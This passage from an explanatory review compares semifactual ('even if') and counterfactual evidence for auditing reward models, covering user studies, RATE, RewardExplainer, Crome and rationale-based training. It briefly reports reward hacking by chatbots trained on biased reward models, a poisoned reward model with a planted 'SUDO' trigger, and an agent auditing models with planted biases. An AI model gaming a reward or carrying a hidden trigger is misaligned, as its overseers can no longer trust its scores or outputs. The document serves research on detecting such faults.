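The most relevant tests of understanding used alterfactuals, which are large changes that leave a case as far from the decision boundary as before. Alterfactuals avoid the main ambiguity of semifactuals, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary "even if" statements.

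In 2022, Mertes and colleagues invented an AI system that judged whether historical documents were forged. It followed fixed rules that the 113 participants did not know:

- A document with 50 words or fewer is a forgery.
- A document with 51 to 150 words is a forgery if its parchment is light or medium in colour.
- Every other document is genuine.

A document's year of creation never affects the system's verdict, and its colour matters only if the document is of medium length. Participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They then predicted the system's verdict on eight documents and rated how relevant each feature was.

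The alterfactual group understood the features' relevance better than any other group, but was not reliably better at predicting the verdicts. Its understanding improved for the parchment colour but not for the year, even though the year was the only feature that never mattered. Participants may have noticed that the colour changed in some alterfactuals and not in others. A single alterfactual could have misled them, because changing the parchment from dark to light makes no difference for a 40-word document but changes the verdict on a 100-word document from genuine to forged.

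Two features of the study weaken this evidence. Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations, so assignment to the groups was no longer fully random. Also, judging from the reported statistics, only 45 people remained in the three groups with explanations.

The 2024 study by Mertes and colleagues used the real image classifier that distinguished ankle boots from sneakers. The 131 participants predicted its label for eight images, half of which it had misclassified. Those who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, predicted better than those who saw only counterfactuals or no explanation. The groups did not differ reliably in how well they understood which features mattered, the reverse of the 2022 result.

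Participants may have learned less about the classifier than their better predictions suggest. They could see the explanations while predicting, and the classifier gives an alterfactual the same label as the original image. Someone who saw a sneaker turned into an obvious boot could guess that the classifier had labeled the original a boot, without knowing why. Asking for predictions about new images without explanations would have been a stricter test.

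Average satisfaction was similar across the groups that saw explanations, at 3.54 for counterfactuals, 3.65 for alterfactuals and 3.58 for both. People were thus no more satisfied with the explanations that better helped them predict the classifier's labels. This is a good reason not to treat the preferences in the loan studies as evidence of understanding.

### From human judgements to a model's causes

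Jiang and colleagues say the attribute changed in a semifactual is "less causally relevant" to the original preference than one changed in a counterfactual. They cite McCloy and Byrne, along with Aryal and Keane's 2023 survey, and use the idea to label attributes as strongly or weakly relevant.

The psychological experiments cannot support this step, because they measured people's beliefs about causes, not the causes themselves. McCloy and Byrne's students had no way to measure how much the painkiller slowed the runner. If people tend to infer a weak cause from "even if", this explains why they may accept the label "weakly relevant", but it is not evidence that the label is correct for a particular reward model.

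The painkiller story shows how the inference can go wrong. The established drug made the runner drowsy, and the newer drug would have done the same. The choice between them made little difference, so a low rating for the choice is reasonable. But it would be wrong to infer that the drug had no effect on the runner.

Jiang and colleagues' labels can be defended without appealing to psychology. If editing one attribute flips a preference and editing another does not, the second attribute can reasonably be called "weakly relevant", as long as the label means only that the edit did not change which response won. The label misleads readers who take it to describe the attribute's effect on the score.

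In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, the prompt concerns a phone number, and the chosen response avoids giving out private information. For the second OpenAssistant DeBERTa model, editing five attributes lowered this response's score the most: sensitivity, informativeness, helpfulness, harmlessness and relevance. Only the sensitivity and informativeness edits flipped the preference. The other three attributes therefore count as weakly relevant, even though editing them lowered the score more than editing any of the remaining ten. In the dog-fight example, an edit that added incorrect information raised the chosen response's score, so correctness also counts as weakly relevant there.

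Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence that their method detects real sensitivities. On the harmlessness data, making the chosen response more harmful was among the edits that most often flipped the second DeBERTa model's preference. That model was the only one of the three they compared that was trained on those data. This supports using flips to find out what a model reacts to, but not the claim that attributes matter less when the preference stays the same.

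### What to tell an auditor

An auditor who reads that "the preference held even if the answer was rude" could easily conclude that rudeness does not affect the score. The ratings in the painkiller experiment suggest that many people would at least lean toward that conclusion. But the participants were students judging a story, and an auditor who knows how reward models work may be more careful.

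The simplest precaution is to report the score before the preference. Three of the earlier edits to the egg answer, A, left it ahead of its competitor, B. The plain "even if" statements about them sound alike, but the scores differ:

| Plain statement | Statement with scores |
|---|---|
| The model would have preferred A even if it had recommended "around" ten minutes. | The new wording left A's score at 2.0. A still beat B, which scored 0.5. |
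| The model would have preferred A even if it had recommended five minutes. | The wrong time lowered A's score from 2.0 to 1.0. A still beat B, which scored 0.5. |
| The model would have preferred A even if it had insulted the user. | The insult raised A's score from 2.0 to 2.6. A was already ahead of B, which scored 0.5. |

A report could also describe when the preference would have changed. The five-minute answer loses to any competitor that scores above 1.0, while the original loses only to those above 2.0. This shows that the error matters even though it did not change the winner here.

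Aryal and Keane's algorithm names the feature that kept a loan decision in place, but an "even if" explanation of a preference also needs to include the change in score. "A would have won even with the wrong time, because its tone is friendly" explains the result but not how much the wrong time lowered A's score, so it might strengthen the impression that the time hardly matters.

The report should also quote the edit, so that the auditor can judge how rude the answer became. It should state how many answers the tester edited and on what topics. "No matter how rude the answer is" is a much stronger claim than "even if". A tester should use it only when the score stayed within a stated tolerance over a wide range of rude edits, and should say what that range was.

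More information does not always help. In the 2022 study by Mertes and colleagues, people who saw both alterfactuals and counterfactuals understood the features less well than those who saw only alterfactuals, possibly because they had too much to take in. In the 2024 study, the combination did no harm. A short statement with two or three scores is probably safer than a full list of edits.

Researchers could test these wordings on auditors. One group would read the plain "even if" statement, another would read it with the scores, and a third would read only the scores. Each auditor would say whether the rudeness had raised the score, lowered it or left it unchanged, or answer that there was no way to tell. For the group given the plain statement, the correct answer is that there is no way to tell. The auditors would also predict whether the rude answer would beat a stronger competitor. If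 those who read only the scores did best, audit reports would be clearer without the words "even if".

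## Unchanged and flipped preferences compared as evidence

A tester can choose which edits to try, but not whether an edit flips the preference. Testers look for changes that leave the preference the same by making large edits, and for changes that reverse it by making small ones.

The best reason to look for unchanged preferences is that blind spots appear only among them. A tester who collected only flips could list everything the model reacts to strongly and never learn that it ignores wrong dates. Semifactuals are also easy to find. If an answer still wins after a very large edit, the developer learns how much change was possible in that comparison without flipping the preference.

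Flips are easier to interpret than unchanged preferences, which may only mean that the edit was too weak. A single clean flip can refute a claim of invariance that sixty unchanged preferences could not establish. A flip caused by a small edit also shows how little has to change to reverse the preference.

### Finding the turning point

Suppose people have ranked eleven versions of the egg answer by rudeness, from 0 for the friendly original to 10 for a stream of abuse. The original scores 2.0, its competitor B scores 0.5, and each step up the scale lowers the score by 0.23 points.

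| Rudeness | Score | Margin over B | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | original |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.04 | unchanged |
| 4 | 1.08 | 0.58 | unchanged |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.12 | unchanged |
| 7 | 0.39 | −0.11 | flipped |
| 10 | −0.30 | −0.80 | flipped |

The highest level of rudeness that leaves the preference unchanged is 6, and the lowest that flips it is 7, so the turning point lies between them. The result at 6 alone wouldn't rule out that the preference holds at any level of rudeness, and the result at 7 alone wouldn't rule out that even slight rudeness flips it.

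The unchanged preference at 2 is much weaker evidence, because the preference could still flip anywhere from 3 upwards, or never. If the tester knows the original margin and assumes that every step reduces it by the same amount, they can conclude from this result only that the reduction is at most 0.75 points per step. The results at 6 and 7 narrow it to between 0.21 and 0.25.

If more rudeness always lowers the score, the tester can find the turning point in four tests, at levels 5, 8, 6 and 7. If the score can rise again, the tester has to test every level. C2C-VAE, the blending method in Aryal and Keane's 2024 comparison, can produce both semifactuals and counterfactuals in a similar way. A single weight controls whether the blend is closer to the original, which gives a semifactual, or to the opposite class, which gives a counterfactual.

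The turning point also depends on the competitor's score. If the competitor scored 1.5, the preference would flip between 2 and 3, and the unchanged preference at 2 would be half of the evidence for the turning point.

Deciding whether the preference flips in the right place still requires a reference judgement. If people would start to prefer B at 4, the non-flips at 4, 5 and 6 are missed changes. If they would stay with the rude answer up to 8, the flips at 7 and 8 are signs of oversensitivity.

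### Which results are surprising

A result is more informative if the tester did not expect it. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that the first flip is equally likely to come at any level from 1 to 10, or not at all. That makes eleven possibilities. Information theory measures the information in a result of probability p as −log₂ p bits:

| Result | Probability beforehand | Information |
|---|---|---|
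| No flip at 2 | 9/11 | 0.29 bits |
| No flip at 6 | 5/11 | 1.14 bits |
| No flip at 10 | 1/11 | 3.46 bits |
| Flip at 10 | 10/11 | 0.14 bits |
| Flip at 7 | 7/11 | 0.65 bits |
| Flip at 1 | 1/11 | 3.46 bits |

Neither an unchanged preference nor a flipped one is inherently better evidence. A preference that stays the same under the worst abuse is exactly as informative as one that flips at the slightest rudeness, because each result leaves only one possibility. Researchers in explainable AI look for the largest semifactual and the smallest counterfactual for the same reason.

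However, a tester cannot count on a surprising result. A test at level 10 would give the expected flip ten times out of eleven, so it yields only 0.44 bits on average, compared with 0.99 bits at level 5. The middle of the scale is therefore a better place to start.

The probability of each result also depends on the attribute. If an edit ought to matter, such as inserting a serious factual error, a developer expects a good reward model to change its preference, so an unchanged preference is usually more informative. If the edit ought not to matter, such as changing only the typeface, a flip is usually more informative because the developer expects no change.

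### Measuring the score change instead

A tester who has the scores does not need to reduce them to whether the preference flipped. Suppose that making an answer blunt lowers its score by 0.3 on average, that the changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that every margin is 1.5. After 30 edits, the standard error of the average change is 0.09, so a drop of 0.3 is easy to detect. But a flip requires a drop of more than 1.5, which happens in about 0.8% of edits. There is a 78% chance that all 30 preferences stay the same, in which case a tester who recorded only preferences would have no sign that the model penalises bluntness.

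RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, measures the average change in score while correcting for side effects of the rewriting. It has five steps:

1. Collect responses and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it does not.
2. Have a language model rewrite each response so that it has the opposite label, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite the result back to the original label.
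4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the score of the version without the attribute from the score of the version with it.
5. Average these differences over all the responses.

If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of response y to label w, the difference for a response that started with the attribute is

δ = r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0))

and for a response that started without it,

δ = r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

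The score of the untouched response appears in neither formula. One of Reber and colleagues' tests shows why. They tested whether the reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scores film reviews differently if they start with a vowel, which it presumably does not, and added typing errors only to the reviews that started with one. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening from "It" to "Great", as instructed, but also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the errors, and also scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites and gets a difference of zero.

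### How well RATE works

As Reber and colleagues added more typing errors, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further below zero, as did the estimate from comparing reviews that start with a vowel with those that do not. The RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a text is positive, and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. The researchers drew a series of samples of about 9,000 film reviews each, with length more strongly associated with positive opinions in each successive sample. The estimate from the simple comparison followed this association. The single-rewrite estimate started near zero and drifted slightly downwards, while the RATE estimate hardly moved.

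A third test used the reward model ArmoRM, for which the true effect of helpfulness was unknown. That effect should still have stayed the same when the researchers selected data in which helpful answers were increasingly complex. RATE again gave the most stable estimates of the three methods.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect. The first assumption fails if, for example, the language model corrects typos only when it makes a text friendlier. The attribute must also make sense for the response. When GPT-4o was told to restore a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, it asked whether they should be "frustratingly square".

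On real reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness. An NCSOFT model designed to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX appeared to reduce length bias less when measured with RATE than with the simple comparison. It may also have started to penalise complexity. RATE is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs roughly $60.

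RATE also gives separate averages for responses that originally had the attribute and those that didn't. These averages can differ widely, as the flip rates for chosen and rejected responses did in the first study.

An average of zero does not establish invariance, however. If bluntness adds half a point to the scores of half the answers and subtracts half a point from the rest, RATE will estimate an effect of zero even though every score changed. The individual differences would show these changes, but they are less reliable than the average because the two rewrites of a single response may have different side effects, which cancel only over many responses.

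Preferences are still useful. Some models pick the better of two responses without scoring either, so the tester has only preferences to work with. When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the answers affects the choice. Reber and colleagues describe the search for flips in individual comparisons as complementary to their method.

### Explanations trained on score changes

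RATE requires someone to name the attribute first. In RewardExplainer, the method of He and colleagues, a language model called the explainer names it instead. The explainer's training has two stages. In the first, it learns to imitate GPT-4o's descriptions of what distinguishes the higher-scored response in a pair from the lower-scored one.

The second stage uses feedback from the reward model. The explainer writes four sets of descriptions for each pair, and the researchers remove duplicates. They test each remaining description by adding the behaviour it describes to one response and removing it from the other. A description passes if both scores move as predicted. Training then makes the explainer more likely to write descriptions that pass.

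A description can pass without the preference flipping, so the method can use both semifactuals and counterfactuals as evidence. But a description can also pass on a tiny change in score. If a behaviour had no effect and the two scores moved up or down at random, the description would still pass a quarter of the time. Requiring a minimum change would make a pass more convincing.

The feedback raised the share of descriptions that passed from 25–40% after the first stage to 38–48% at the end. The descriptions also became better guides to which response the reward model had preferred, with accuracy rising from 61–80% to 82–92%.

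He and colleagues then looked for biases in RM-Mistral-7B. From only 50 response pairs, they arrived at six candidates. They illustrate each one with a change to the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy":

| Candidate bias | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | repeats the estimate in a second sentence |
| Polished prestige style | "can expect" becomes "may anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | first restates the user's earlier figure of 68% |
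| Scope broadening | mentions other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | "can" becomes "should" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | adds a confidence level of roughly 80–90% |

These are only possible faults, because extra context or a caveat sometimes improves an answer. The last example probably makes this answer worse, since nothing in the user's question supports the confidence level.

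To reduce the biases, the researchers took pairs with human labels, left the better response unchanged and added one of the biases to the worse response. They kept a pair only if the better response was still better, then continued training the reward model on the remaining pairs. Each pair is in effect an "even if" statement for the model to learn: the better response should win even if the worse one sounds more polished.

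The table compares the original models with versions trained on additional ordinary preference data and versions trained on the same amount of targeted data. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general ability to evaluate answers.

| Reward model | Training | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | original | 70.2 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
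| | ordinary data | 74.8 | 65.1 | 59.4 |
| | targeted data | 77.8 | 70.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | original | 70.2 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| | ordinary data | 76.2 | 70.1 | 61.6 |
| | targeted data | 78.7 | 74.5 | 62.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | original | 76.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 |
| | ordinary data | 77.6 | 76.4 | 71.5 |
| | targeted data | 78.0 | 76.6 | 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of the first two models' gains on RewardHackBench. On JudgeBiasBench it produced less than a third, so the targeted pairs probably helped there. The newer Skywork model gained about one point or less on either benchmark, hardly more than it gained from ordinary data alone.

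Good benchmark results do not guarantee that repairing a reward model will help when a developer trains a chatbot with the repaired model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves this with four cases that have the same audit texts, true quality scores, and reward model before and after the repair. Only the chatbot's behaviour before training differs, so every statistic calculated from the audit texts is identical across the cases. Yet the repair improves the result of training in some cases and worsens it in others. For example, a repaired reward model might stop favouring long answers but still favour confident ones. If the chatbot can easily become overconfident, training would then push it in that direction instead, and the repair could do harm. The proof covers both rankings and scores, so measuring score changes instead of flips does not solve this problem.

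### Teaching reward models what matters and what does not

Training results offer indirect evidence about the two kinds of example. If a model learns different things from examples that should change its output and examples that should leave it unchanged, the two kinds probably carry different information.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced Crome, which trains reward models on both unchanged and flipped preferences. A language model first lists qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then improves or worsens one quality of an answer at a time, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

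The other pairs carry a tie label. To make most of them, the researchers place two answers under an unrelated question. If both egg answers appear under a question about tax, neither is any use, so their differences in tone and length should not matter. With m as the difference between the two scores, the penalty for a tie pair is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tie label is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.95 when they differ by 1.5. A tie label is a stricter requirement than an unchanged preference, because it pushes the scores together. The label may sometimes be wrong, since people may well prefer a harmless answer to a dangerous one even when neither answers the question.

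Crome keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or uncertain. When a damaged answer scored about the same as the original, the score barely reflected a change that mattered, so the filter keeps these apparent failures for training.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons that reward models built on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs made from answers to other questions.

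| Training method | Held-out comparisons from the training source | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% |

The researchers had to reconstruct reWordBench because it was not public at the time. Crome had the best results on both benchmarks, although it was slightly behind on comparisons like those it trained on. On RewardBench's subtle chat comparisons, Crome scored 65.8%, below RRM's 69.2% but above the 58.9% from ordinary training.

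Srivastava and colleagues tested what the tie pairs contributed by training one version on only the quality pairs and four on the quality pairs plus various kinds of tie pair. All four did better on average than the version without ties, whose results appear only in graphs. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The version that did best on reWordBench used ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the substance of the better one without changing its style.

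The experiment therefore supports adding tie pairs, which show differences that should not matter, to the quality pairs. It does not show which kind is more valuable, because every version included the quality pairs.

### An earlier experiment with text classifiers

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared semifactual and counterfactual training data more directly in *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*. Their classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative. People marked the phrases that justified each label, such as "100% bad", and software replaced 5% of the other words. The new review kept the original label, on the reasoning that the label would have been the same even if those words had been different.

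In a later step, people also checked which phrases the classifier relied on. If the classifier treated a film's title as a sign of a good review, the software replaced the title. If the classifier missed an important phrase, the software added the sentence containing that phrase as a new example.

The counterfactuals came from earlier studies, in which people or software changed each review just enough to reverse its verdict. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier on IMDb film reviews, the source of the training data, and on four other collections of texts:

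| Training data | IMDb | SemEval (tweets) | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50 reviews, 350 semifactuals | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 reviews, 700 new examples after human checks | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,707 reviews, 1,707 counterfactuals by people | 92.7% | 70.0% | 80.3% | 91.9% | 90.5% |
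| 1,707 reviews, 1,707 counterfactuals by software | 91.8% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that training on 100 reviews with their method beat training on 3,414 with handwritten counterfactuals on all four other collections. The largest gap, on tweets, probably reflects overfitting to film reviews rather than the type of example, since the classifier trained on all 1,707 reviews without counterfactuals did almost as badly there. Software-generated counterfactuals raised that classifier's accuracy on tweets by about eight points. On Amazon reviews, the semifactual and counterfactual methods performed almost equally well.

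A fairer test of the semifactuals holds the number of original reviews at 50. Copying those reviews until there were 400 examples did not help. Replacing words at random, including the important ones, helped a little. Leaving the important phrases intact added another 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the collection. This suggests that the classifier learned something from examples of what should not matter, though the gain was modest and results varied a lot between runs.

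The method also saved some human effort. Marking the phrases in a review took 184 seconds on average, compared with 300 seconds to write a counterfactual. Most of the paper's reported 28-fold gain in efficiency comes from using 100 reviews instead of 1,707.

Neither experiment shows whether unchanged or flipped preferences are better for diagnosis, because an example that is useful for training a model may not be the best way to find out what the model already ignores. Both experiments also had labels for whether the output should change, whereas a tester still needs a reference judgement on this.

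### Testing models with known invariances

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of evidence would run both searches on reward models with known invariances. No published study appears to have done this. RATE's first two validation tests come closest, since one used a reward model that presumably ignored opening vowels and the other a classifier that presumably ignored length. But the researchers did not plant these invariances or compare searches for large non-flips and small flips. The poisoned reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* had a planted reaction to the word "SUDO", so it could show that flips detect a known sensitivity, but not how well any method detects a known invariance.

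Neither a flipped nor an unchanged preference is evidence about an attribute that nobody edits. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similar kind of experiment on language models, in which an AI agent audits models with planted biases related to race, gender or age, and another language model rates its conclusions from 1 to 5. In one age-biased model, the agent found part of the problem every time when it could only question the model, with ratings of 3.00 to 3.33. When it could also steer the model's internal activity, every rating was 1.00, because it had started investigating a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age.

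Researchers could plant a blind spot in a reward model by labeling answers that differ only in a date as ties, then check on new examples that the model ignores dates. One group of testers would search for the largest edits that leave the preference unchanged, a second for the smallest edits that flip it, and a third would measure score changes. All three groups would have the same number of edits and would not know what the researchers had planted. Each group would then list the attributes it believed the model ignored, and the researchers would count the blind spots it found and the ones it wrongly reported.
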